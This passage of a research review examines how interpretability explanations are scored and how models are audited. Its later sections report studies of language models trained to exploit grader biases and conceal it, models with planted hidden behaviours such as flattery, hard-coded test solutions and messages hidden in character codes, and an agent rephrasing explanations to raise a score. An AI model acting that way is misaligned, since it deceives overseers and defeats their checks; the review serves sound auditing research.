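Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may always be able to describe something by combining existing words, but they argue for new words because long descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to spell out the idea every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the paper's title, because something that takes a paragraph to describe can still be described with existing words.

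In a follow-up experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, without changing anything else in it. They trained each word on examples of answers with some property, such as flattery or brevity, so that using the word in a request would produce answers with that property. They then asked the model what each word meant and, for comparison, replaced the word in the request with the model's description or synonym.

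The table shows how much each request closed the gap between the model's default answers and the training examples. The right-hand column leaves out one property, frequent use of the word "like".

| What the request contained | Average of seven properties | Average without "like" |
|---|---|---|
| The new word | 92% | 90% |
| The model's long description | 83% | 92% |
| The best single synonym | 39% | 45% |

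The new word's overall lead over the long description comes entirely from "like", where the description closed only 32 per cent of the gap. Anyone could have described that property in five words, so the fault was in the model's description, not in English. These results suggest that existing language is enough if the description can be long, but that single existing words do badly. However, the researchers chose properties that people already understand, so the experiment can't show whether this also holds for concepts that people lack.

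It also gives a reason for caution about treating a model's reaction as proof that a description is right. One of the new words stood for single-sentence answers, and the model listed "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. By this test "lack" is a fairly good description of the new word, but a person who read it wouldn't guess that it meant short answers.

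Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar objection to an Anthropic method that turns a model's activations into English text and then rebuilds the activations from that text. The rebuilt activations recover about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Šekrst and Geld point out that this shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, as a catalogue number identifies a book. The text could still be wrong about the activation's role in the model.

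### Teaching by example

People can learn a concept from examples without anyone describing it. Schut and colleagues tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of the game. Each studied three or four of AlphaZero's concepts, and no two had the same set. The grandmasters never saw labels for the concepts. They first solved about four puzzles for each concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

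| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, these results can't give a standard error below about 0.3. With an error that large, a gain of this size would happen by luck about 2 per cent of the time or more, so the evidence for some improvement is decent but not overwhelming.

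The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is weaker. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think players this strong do that anyway. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to test this. They did run that comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. But it also became better at random positions, so some of what it learned wasn't specific to the concept.

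The final puzzles tested whether a person can predict what the system will do in a new situation, which most feature tests don't do. However, the concept applied in every puzzle, so a player who had learned to use it everywhere, even where doing so loses the game, could have scored just as well. The study therefore resembles a detection test in which every passage activates the feature.

Researchers could use the same design for an SAE feature that nobody can describe. A reviewer would see some prompts and what the model writes for each, both with the feature intact and with it ablated. The reviewer would then predict the effect of ablation on new prompts, including some where it changes nothing. This would take far longer than reading a feature page and is only worth trying with reviewers who know the subject well enough to notice the pattern.

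### Comparing features with measurements

If a feature responds to something measurable, people can check it without first agreeing on a description. To find features for position, Sun and colleagues calculated how closely the model's activity along each dense feature's direction followed the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They then added line breaks that didn't begin a new paragraph, and the paragraph feature did not respond to them. This showed that distance from the last line break had only been a stand-in for distance from the start of the paragraph.

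Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) took this approach much further in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, a study of PolarBERT, which works out a neutrino's direction of travel from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. A reviewer has no intuition for such data, but physicists can measure the brightness of each event and the share of its signals that are likely to be noise. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the model's summary of simulated events and compared the features with these quantities.

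The clearest match was a feature for events that are both bright and clean, meaning that few of their signals are of the noisier kind. The feature is more active on a random bright, clean event than on a random dim, noisy one 91 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Noisy events also tend to have less light, so the researchers compared events of similar brightness, signal count and direction, and the figure was still at least 79 per cent. A comparison of bright and dim clean events showed that the feature also responds to brightness. A reviewer who looked only at noise would have named it "clean events" and left out brightness.

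The feature also became less active, as expected, when the researchers altered the events by adding artificial noise signals or removing real ones. All four SAEs they trained from different seeds had a similar feature, which passed the same checks in three of them. This is stronger evidence about what activates a feature than exists for most language-model features.

The method works only for quantities that somebody has thought to measure. Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the quantities tested. They could represent concepts that people lack, mixtures, or nothing in particular. Averages can also be misleading. Another feature's average activation rises steadily with brightness (correlation 0.92), but its activation on individual events barely correlates with their brightness (0.05). Someone who named it "brightness" from a plot of the averages would predict its activation on a single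 event hardly better than by guessing.

### Foreseeing a feature's effect

The bright-and-clean feature had almost no effect on PolarBERT's main task. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed it, the model's error in direction changed by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features. Replacing the whole summary with an average changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. The researchers then trained a second output on the same summary to predict the size of the model's error. Removing the same feature raised that prediction considerably, for example from 9 degrees to about 12.6. The feature and its explanation were the same in both tests, and only the output that used the feature was different.

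A physicist might have guessed this, since the quality of an event matters more for judging an error than for finding a direction. The effect of the feature that follows average brightness is harder to predict. Turning it either up or down made the predicted directions worse, apparently because the model depends on it staying near its natural value, whereas its name suggests that turning it up would make the model treat an event as brighter. The direction inside the model that most affects its predictions, summed over all events, matches none of the measured quantities.

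The language-model examples are mixed too. Researchers studying feature 7541 turned up either it or its partner while the model continued a text, and a language model judged which of the two subjects the continuation resembled. It couldn't decide in 4 per cent of cases when it had examples from the same text to compare against, and in 71 per cent when the examples came from other texts. Someone who has seen the feature's effect in one article can probably predict its effect on the rest of that article, but not on a different article.

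The weekday circle allows the best predictions. Someone who understands it can predict that moving the model's point from Monday to Friday should change its answer to "What day is three days later?" from Thursday to Monday. But they also need to know which model they are dealing with, because GPT-2 has the same circle and gets only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

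## Language models as checkers

Many of the scores quoted so far came from language models, because few research groups could pay people to read millions of feature pages. Someone who opens a feature on Neuronpedia may see an explanation that one model wrote and a score that another model gave it. Whether such a score can replace a human check depends on how often models and careful people agree, and on which mistakes both miss.

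### From examples to a score

Most automated interpretability follows a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set out in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A program collects texts that activate a neuron, a language model writes an explanation based on them, and a model given only the explanation predicts the neuron's activations on other text. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

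GPT-4 also made the predictions, one for every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations p, over all the tokens in the test passages:

r = Σ(a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(p − mean of p)²]

Suppose that a feature responds to words for round things, but its explanation is "the word 'round'".

| | on | a | round | glass | disc |
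|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 28 / √(12.8 × 80), or 0.875, even though the prediction misses "disc" completely. Predicting 10 instead of 4 does not in itself lower the score, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features and replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. They had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, explain each feature from 40 passages of 32 tokens, then tested the explanations with detection and fuzzing. They argue that because a typical feature is active in fewer than one context in 10,000, it matters more whether an explanation rules out contexts where the feature is inactive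 than whether it predicts exactly how strongly the feature activates in the rest.

Scorers' yes-or-no answers usually get a balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages judged active + share of inactive passages judged inactive)

EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones. A model that answered "active" every time would be right on 71 per cent of them, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50 per cent. A model that answered "active" for 40 of the active passages and 3 of the inactive ones would have a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.80 + 0.85), or 82.5 per cent.

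Detection and fuzzing scores can differ in a useful way. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" identifies the right token, so it can score well on fuzzing, but it will score worse on detection if the test includes other uses of "stop".

### The price of a score

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 to explain and score 1.5 million features of GPT-2, and that its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the saving comes from shorter prompts. Simulating a feature on five passages took about 24,000 prompt tokens, while detection took fewer than 800.

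These prices seem to cover only five test passages per feature. EleutherAI lists $3,400 per million features for writing explanations with Claude, and $2,540 per million for scoring them on one batch of five passages each. At those rates, 1.5 million features would cost $8,910, close to the advertised total. The full test of 70 passages needs 14 batches per feature, which would raise the total to about $58,000.

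Scoring has since become cheaper. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) puts the price of running detection on 100,000 features, with 100 passages each, at $58. This is the price with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. The table applies this price and some others to the roughly 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The Jev and Llama prices cover only the scoring.

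| Checker | Price per feature | 12 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, detection | $0.0006 | $7,000 |
| Llama 70B, detection (estimate) | $0.006 | $71,000 |
| Jev, simulation | $0.009 | $112,000 |
| An AI agent that runs its own experiments | $0.39 to $1.70 | $4.7 to $20 million |
| Crowd workers, at the price for photographs | $0.72 | $8.6 million |
| Crowd workers, at the estimated price for text | $3 | $36 million |

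The agent's price comes from a study by Parkhamchuk and Payne in the SPAR research programme. Their agent wrote near misses, steered the model and revised its explanations, much as a careful person would. It cost about as much as crowd workers who look at photographs. The very low prices are for models that read an explanation and some passages and answer yes or no.

### How often models and people agree

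In 2023, models were still clearly worse than people at this work. Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and score explanations as a human baseline. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and most scored poorly. The average simulation score was 0.160 on the 400 neurons that Chen later sampled. Atkinson and Feucht report that GPT-4's predictions from a given explanation were also worse than people's. But people tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores, which was some evidence that the scores measured something people care about.

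The intruder test compares people and models more directly, because both can do exactly the same task. On the 56 features that Paulo and Belrose tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy, so largely the same features were easy for both. Human accuracy was mostly higher. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign, since a model that recognised patterns too convoluted for people would have scored higher than people did.

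The choice of model matters, however. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent, and its accuracy correlated at 0.64 with the person's. The accuracy of the four larger models correlated at 0.77 to 0.84 with the person's and at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another's. The correlations with the person must be lower partly because of noise, since the person judged 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature and the models judged 100. But the models may also share mistakes that a person wouldn't make, in which case a second model would be a poor check on the first.

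People and models can share mistakes too. In the C²R study, people agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3 per cent of passages, but in larger samples the model was wrong on about 8 per cent. If both rates held for the same passages, people must have given the same wrong answer as the model on at least 5.3 per cent of them, or about two-thirds of the model's mistakes. This is unsurprising, since both had learned what the feature responds to from the same kind of page. High agreement shows that a model can stand in for a person who does the same task, but it is much weaker evidence that either is right.

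Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more demanding comparison in *From Input to Output*. Their agent explains what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. In their example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so it links cats to affectionate language. A language model rates the proposed connection from 1 to 5, and a rating of at least 4 passes.

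Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the connections for 40 features without seeing the model's ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the model's. They agreed with its pass-or-fail verdict on 38 and 37 of the 40 features, so they disagreed with each other's verdicts on at most five. With a sample this small, 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 83 to 99 per cent.

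A second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with the first on 80.4 per cent of the same kind of verdict. It judged many more features than the 40 used to compare the first model with people, and those 40 may have included more clear-cut cases. This might explain the surprising result that the first model agreed with people more often than with another model.

For vision SAEs, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also reports a correlation between scores based on a model's explanations and those based on people's explanations. The model did better than the human users, but the direct comparison covers only two features.

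### Expert explanations that scored badly

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by reviewing the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, along with explanations that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written using Delphi, EleutherAI's software for this pipeline. They required an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed.

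| Reason for failure | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the inputs of a feature that seemed to be output-centric | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One of the wrong explanations was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". One of the overlong ones listed days and time ranges in 89 words, while Parkhamchuk and Payne used 14 to describe the feature as temporal information in announcements of formal events. The failure rate of 38 per cent depends on their own strict criteria, and only two of the failures were plainly false. But a model that checks only whether an explanation predicts activations is not checking its length or whether it describes what the feature promotes.

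Experts in interpretability then explained 27 features. They used Neuronpedia, tried their own prompts and steered the model. Haiku 4.5 scored their explanations alongside Delphi's and the agent's.

| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |

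One possible reason is that the scorer gives good explanations low scores. The experts had tried to account for a feature's weaker activations, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total. Their explanations therefore contained qualifications, which Haiku may have applied badly. Parkhamchuk and Payne also propose that many features have no clean explanation because the SAE has split or mixed the model's concepts, which limits how well any explanation can score. They call their evidence for this weak.

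The feature for "so far" supports the first reading. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection. An expert's explanation scored 59 per cent. It said that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation also covers "so far", so a reader who applied it correctly should have found nearly all the passages that Delphi's finds. Even if the extra phrases were wrong, they would cause false alarms only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date", which are uncommon. Most of the lost points must therefore come from how Haiku applied the explanation.

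Some evidence does point to the features rather than the scorer. The best explanation from any source averaged 91.6 per cent over three tests for features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7 per cent for features where no token accounted for as much as a tenth. Each group had only five features, though, and a feature spread over many tokens may need a complicated explanation that the scorer can't apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne could find out whether the scorer is the problem by having people do the same detection test with the experts' explanations. If people scored 85 per cent where Haiku scored 58, the scorer would be at fault.

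Whichever reading is right, trying to raise the score is a poor way to improve explanations. On one feature, the agent rephrased its explanation 45 times to try to gain two per cent, without investigating the feature further. It could steer the model to find output-centric features but rarely did, since steering results don't improve detection or fuzzing scores. For one such feature, an expert correctly wrote that it predicts a word related to applications. This explanation scored 55 per cent on detection, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5 per cent. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent.

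### High scores without reading the explanation

A fuzzing test marks certain tokens in each passage, and the marks can give away the answer, as they might in the intruder test. Chen studied 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. Neuronpedia had usually cropped the active passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation was on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them. In the inactive passages, the software places the marks with a random-number generator that restarts from the same seed each time, so it repeatedly marks the same positions and almost never marks the ninth token.

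On these passages, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations.

The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's current code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on the inactive passages were instead at random positions, the rule's expected score would be 0.880, and its advantage over the models could be due to chance. A second rule avoids this problem because it only counts the marks, which average 3.6 in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. It scores 0.969.

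None of this shows that the language models used the shortcut. For each model that Chen checked, the mark in the centre pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 passages, and the model rarely chose that answer. A model could have reached its score of 0.838 by reading the explanations. But a rule that ignores the explanations can score higher, so the 0.838 alone is no evidence that the explanations are good.

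A simple control is to give the scorer explanations that belong to other features. On detection, where the passages have no marks, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504 when Chen shuffled the explanations, so Jev must have been using them. Chen also recommends reporting the model's score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

The shortcuts may do less harm when researchers only want to know which of two features has the better explanation. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on passages cut at random from ordinary text, but the 49 features ranked similarly on both sets (correlation 0.732). The passages also differed in length and in the share that were active, so the shortcut doesn't account for the whole drop. With so few features, the test could also have missed a partial change in the ranking.

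Chen found another leak in the current version of Delphi. The explainer has already read 10 of the 50 examples used to test each explanation. This may have helped Delphi's explanations in the comparison with the experts, but it can't account for the whole 27-point gap on detection, because those 10 examples can change the score by at most 20 points.

### Features of untrained networks

Even a scorer that reads every explanation properly can give high scores to features that reveal nothing about what a model has learned. Chen cites *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, in which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on networks with random weights also score well.

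A feature can have a good explanation even in a model with shuffled weights, as the feature for "span" did. The score measures only how well the explanation fits the activations, so researchers who want to claim that a network has learned something should run the same pipeline on a randomized version of the network and report both scores.

They should also test the feature's effect on the model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature was active. It then took the features with the strongest association and ablated them on new text. If the label describes how the model uses the feature, ablation should make the model worse at predicting that token in particular.

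This happened for 45 per cent of the 405 features they could compare, against 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity. A close fit is therefore evidence that the model uses a feature as described, but more than half of the labels with a very good fit got no support from ablation. Some of those labels may still be right, if the effect of a single feature was too small to detect. The share that ablation supported varied between layers, from 24 to 58 per cent.

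### Describing whole activations

The Anthropic method that Šekrst and Geld criticised has a language model describe a whole activation vector in words, without using features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call it a natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ.

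Nobody knows what an activation "really" means, so researchers have no correct answer to compare the text with. They compare the two vectors instead:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The result is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing that average, and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation, and the result was about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that led to accurate reconstructions, which raised the result to between 0.6 and 0.8.

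The two copies could have developed a private code, so that the paragraphs were useful for reconstruction but meaningless to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the text, reordering its points and translating it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, accurate reconstruction doesn't make every statement in the text true. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a hungry rabbit, the verbalizer generated a false statement that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Such fabrications were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved, so the reconstruction score alone would not have revealed them.

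Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. Two other signs were more useful. Claims were more likely to be true if they were about the general theme rather than specific details, or if they reappeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

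They tested these signs only on claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Reading the input can't settle whether the model suspects it is being tested. Two of the researchers read 186 descriptions and agreed 97 per cent of the time with a model that judged whether each one expressed such a suspicion. This shows that the judging model understood the descriptions as people do, but not that the descriptions were right. Better evidence for the descriptions is that they expressed suspicion more often when the researchers steered the model towards it and less often when they steered it away.

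The most convincing case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had identified Russian as the user's real language. This led the researchers to guess that someone had translated the questions in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later confirmed the guess by finding training data like that.

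Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether its method helps with auditing. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that grades its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent audited the target and won if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting such biases. Without access to the target's training data, agents that used the method won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents that lacked the method won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs turned up features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them.

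This is a clear improvement on a hard task, though the agents still failed about six times out of seven. No person acted as an auditor, and another model judged whether the agents had succeeded, using a rubric that two researchers had tuned on 22 reports. Training the method on a later layer also changed the descriptions, which then mentioned particular biases but not the general idea of exploiting the grader.

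People couldn't read all of the verbalizer's output for a long transcript. It writes about 500 tokens, or some 375 words, for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The descriptions for a transcript of that length would total 3.75 million words and take about 260 hours to read. Someone therefore has to choose which tokens to look at or have another model summarise the descriptions.

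### What a person still has to check

When a language model scores an explanation, a person first has to check that the score depends on the explanation. The controls, which use shuffled explanations or rules that ignore the explanation, take almost no human time, but someone has to run them for every new set of test passages. Chen found different shortcuts in different versions of the software, so a good control result from an earlier version may not apply to scores from a later one.

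Someone also has to read a few dozen of the test passages to see whether the inactive ones include any near misses. This is the best chance to catch mistakes that people and models share, as long as the person looks at evidence the model didn't have, such as passages from another dataset or the effect of ablating the feature.

Finally, a person can measure how often the scorer is wrong by rechecking a random sample of its verdicts without seeing them first. Suppose that a model passes 9 million of 12 million explanations and fails the other 3 million. A reviewer rechecks 200 from each group and finds that 160 of the passes and 50 of the failures are good explanations. The estimated share of good explanations in the whole dictionary is

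(9 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.25) / 12 = 66 per cent

give or take about 4 points, instead of the 75 per cent that the model reported. At 17 minutes each, the 400 checks would take about 113 hours. They would correct the total, but they wouldn't show which of the 9 million explanations that passed are the 1.8 million bad ones.

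## Auditing a model with limited human attention

An audit starts from a question about a model, such as whether it cheats on programming tasks or treats some users differently. The auditor doesn't have to understand every feature to answer it. A program can pick out the features most likely to matter, and people can spend their time on those. This makes the audit feasible, but the result depends heavily on how the program selects features.

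### From a question to a short list

Suppose an auditor suspects a model of praising bad code when users say they wrote it themselves. The auditor collects prompts in which the user claims to have written the code, and others in which the same code comes from somebody else. A program runs the model on both sets, records which features are active, and ranks them. The auditor has to decide what to rank them by, and these invented numbers show why the choice matters.

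| Feature | Activation, user's own code | Activation, somebody else's code | Change in the rate of praise when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python syntax | 9.0 | 9.0 | −1 point |
| "I" and "my" | 4.0 | 0.5 | −3 points |
| Reassurance | 2.0 | 0.8 | −25 points |

Python syntax comes first if the program ranks features by activation, "I" and "my" if it ranks them by the difference between the two sets, and reassurance if it ranks them by effect. Effect is closest to what the auditor wants to know, but ablating thousands of features on every prompt takes a lot of computing. Gradients give an estimate of the effect with less computing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports preliminary work on another shortcut, which uses a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

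The auditor then reads the pages at the top of the list, checks the explanations that look relevant, and ablates or amplifies the few remaining features on new prompts. If a page takes three minutes, a hundred pages take five hours. Reading 100 random activations for each of the ten best candidates takes about three more hours, and testing three of them by intervention might take a day each. The whole job fits into a working week, whereas one pass through the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take 850 years.

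A poor choice of prompts is the hardest mistake to fix later, because a feature that is never active on those prompts can't be on the list of features to check.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test this kind of search by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave teams of people a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

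Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a hidden objective in a model, but this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. Four teams are also too few to show which tools led to success. Researchers can't get more data by running the same game again, because the participants now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or inventing citations about AI safety. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two were trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. One model in each pair received tougher training not to confess.

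The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with a model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. This standard is generous, since a person would have to check ten guesses to learn which one was true. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

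The SAE tool follows the workflow above, with the choices already made. It runs the model on 50 general questions meant to draw out hidden behaviour and takes the 50 most active features at each token. Assuming an average of 30 tokens per prompt, that makes 75,000 labels, many of them repeats. At two seconds each, a person would need about 42 hours to read them. To shorten the list, a language model filters out features whose labels are about grammar or other low-level patterns, and tokens whose active features have no common theme.

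After all this, SAEs gave the agent little benefit on any kind of model. The table shows how some of the other tools did.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's role, from many generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the tool chooses, for many generated prompts | 51.6% |
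| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only what the model writes. Most of their advantage comes from a helper model that generates up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The SAE tool had no equivalent, because the agent couldn't choose the prompts and got the same fixed list each time. The comparison therefore tests this SAE tool fairly, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs in general.

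The features clearly helped in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. In a single comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, but Sheshadri and colleagues could pick this example from 56 models. Other tools did better still on this model. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits.

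On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training against confessing, the best tool beat ordinary chat by only 2.1 percentage points. This is discouraging because nobody knows which of the four versions most resembles a model that develops a bad habit without anyone planting it.

A person might do better than Haiku 4.5 with the same list, but *AuditBench* doesn't test this, and there seems to be no study of comparable size with human auditors. Access to a model's internals may also matter more in other cases. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which studying outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability.

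### Narrowing by subject

An auditor who knows which subject to worry about can narrow down the features before anyone reads them. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, did this for pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They published explanations of 1,758 features from SAEs on five of its layers. If all five SAEs have 20,480 features, as the ones they describe in detail do, the list is 1.7 per cent of the total. Reading it at three minutes per feature would take 88 hours, compared with more than two and a half working years for all the features.

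To find these features, they paired each query on one of the four subjects with a version that a language model had rewritten to remove the subject while changing as little else as possible. They then calculated each feature's specificity and sensitivity, using the original queries as positive examples of the subject and the rewritten versions as negative examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs about terror. A feature that is active on 300 of the queries and 20 of the twins has a specificity of 94 per cent and a sensitivity of 30 per cent. Another feature, active on ten queries about one explosive and on no twins, has a specificity of 100 per cent but a sensitivity of only 1 per cent. The method keeps features that exceed a threshold on both measures, so any sensitivity threshold above 1 per cent excludes the explosive feature, which may be the one an auditor most wants to see. Weng and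 colleagues reduce this problem by examining subclasses of each subject.

The explanations on the resulting list are rough. Weng and colleagues tried three models for writing them, and the best averaged a simulation score of 0.33. About 80 per cent of the explanations scored above 0.2, the level at which the researchers consider a feature interpretable to people, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in a feature's activation. A reviewer can use such a list to decide where to look, but still has to find out what each feature does.

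The method also needs a subject that researchers can remove from a query. They can pair a query about bombs with a similar one that isn't about bombs, but they can't remove deception from a query in the same way, because a model can answer the same harmless query honestly or dishonestly. To look for deception with this method, they would have to pair honest answers with dishonest ones and know which were which.

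### What a search by label misses

An auditor with a list of labels will probably search it for words such as "cheating" or "deception". This search can fail even when the SAE and its labels score well on the usual measures.

A harmful behaviour may depend on a feature with a harmless label. In one of the *AuditBench* behaviours, the model writes code that works only for the given test cases and presents it as a complete solution. The SAE tool found a directly relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label is accurate, so better labelling wouldn't have helped. But nothing in it suggests cheating, and the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is easier to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis than to think of the right hypothesis.

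Labels based on what activates a unit can also omit the unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automated description doesn't include the name, so a search for "John" would miss the neuron.

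The filters that make a list readable add to this risk. In another *AuditBench* behaviour, the model hides messages about AI welfare in text as numerical character codes. A feature for strings of such codes could easily look like a low-level pattern, and the filter would remove it before the agent saw the list. An auditor can guard against being misled by harmless-sounding labels by ranking features by their effect and testing the top ones regardless of their labels. Even then, a reader who has just gone through hundreds of harmless features may overlook an important one.

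The SAE may also never have learned the feature. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs, each with 20,480 features, on the output of the same group of neurons and varied only how many features could be active at once.

| Features active at once | Reconstruction error | Safety features found | Their average simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
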